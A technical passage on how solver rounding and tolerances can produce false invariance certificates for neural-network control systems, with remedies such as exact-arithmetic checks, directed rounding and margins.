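The face test is equivalent to invariance in exact arithmetic, but solvers use rounded numbers and tolerances. Some of the resulting errors are harmless. For example, solvers typically accept a binary variable within about 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1, so if U is 10,000, a neuron that should output 0 may output up to 0.1. The program then allows successors that the real system does not have, so it may reject an invariant set.

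Other errors can lead to a false certificate:

- If L, U or M is too small, the constraints exclude real states, and the solver may miss one that leaves. These constants should therefore be as small as possible while remaining provably large enough.
- A solver that stops early has found a state with a high value of C_j f(x), but other states may have higher ones. The test must use the solver's upper bound on the maximum.
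- A rounding error in a linear program can make the solver discard a branch that contains a violation. As with missing edges in the transition graph, multipliers from Farkas' lemma allow a separate program to check each discarded branch in exact arithmetic.

Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up is enough for the box method. Ye and colleagues do not mention doing this.

The network also runs in rounded arithmetic, so its output differs slightly from the function the proof describes. A set with some margin on every face can absorb such differences, but the large set in the 2024 case study has no margin on its left face. States just to the left of (0, −10) move to about −8.15 plus the input in the first coordinate. Since the input is at most 1, they reach at most about −7.15, exactly where the left face lies. An arbitrarily small error to the left can therefore take a state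 out of the set. Repeating the computation with a small disturbance that covers the rounding errors would show whether a slightly different set is robustly invariant.
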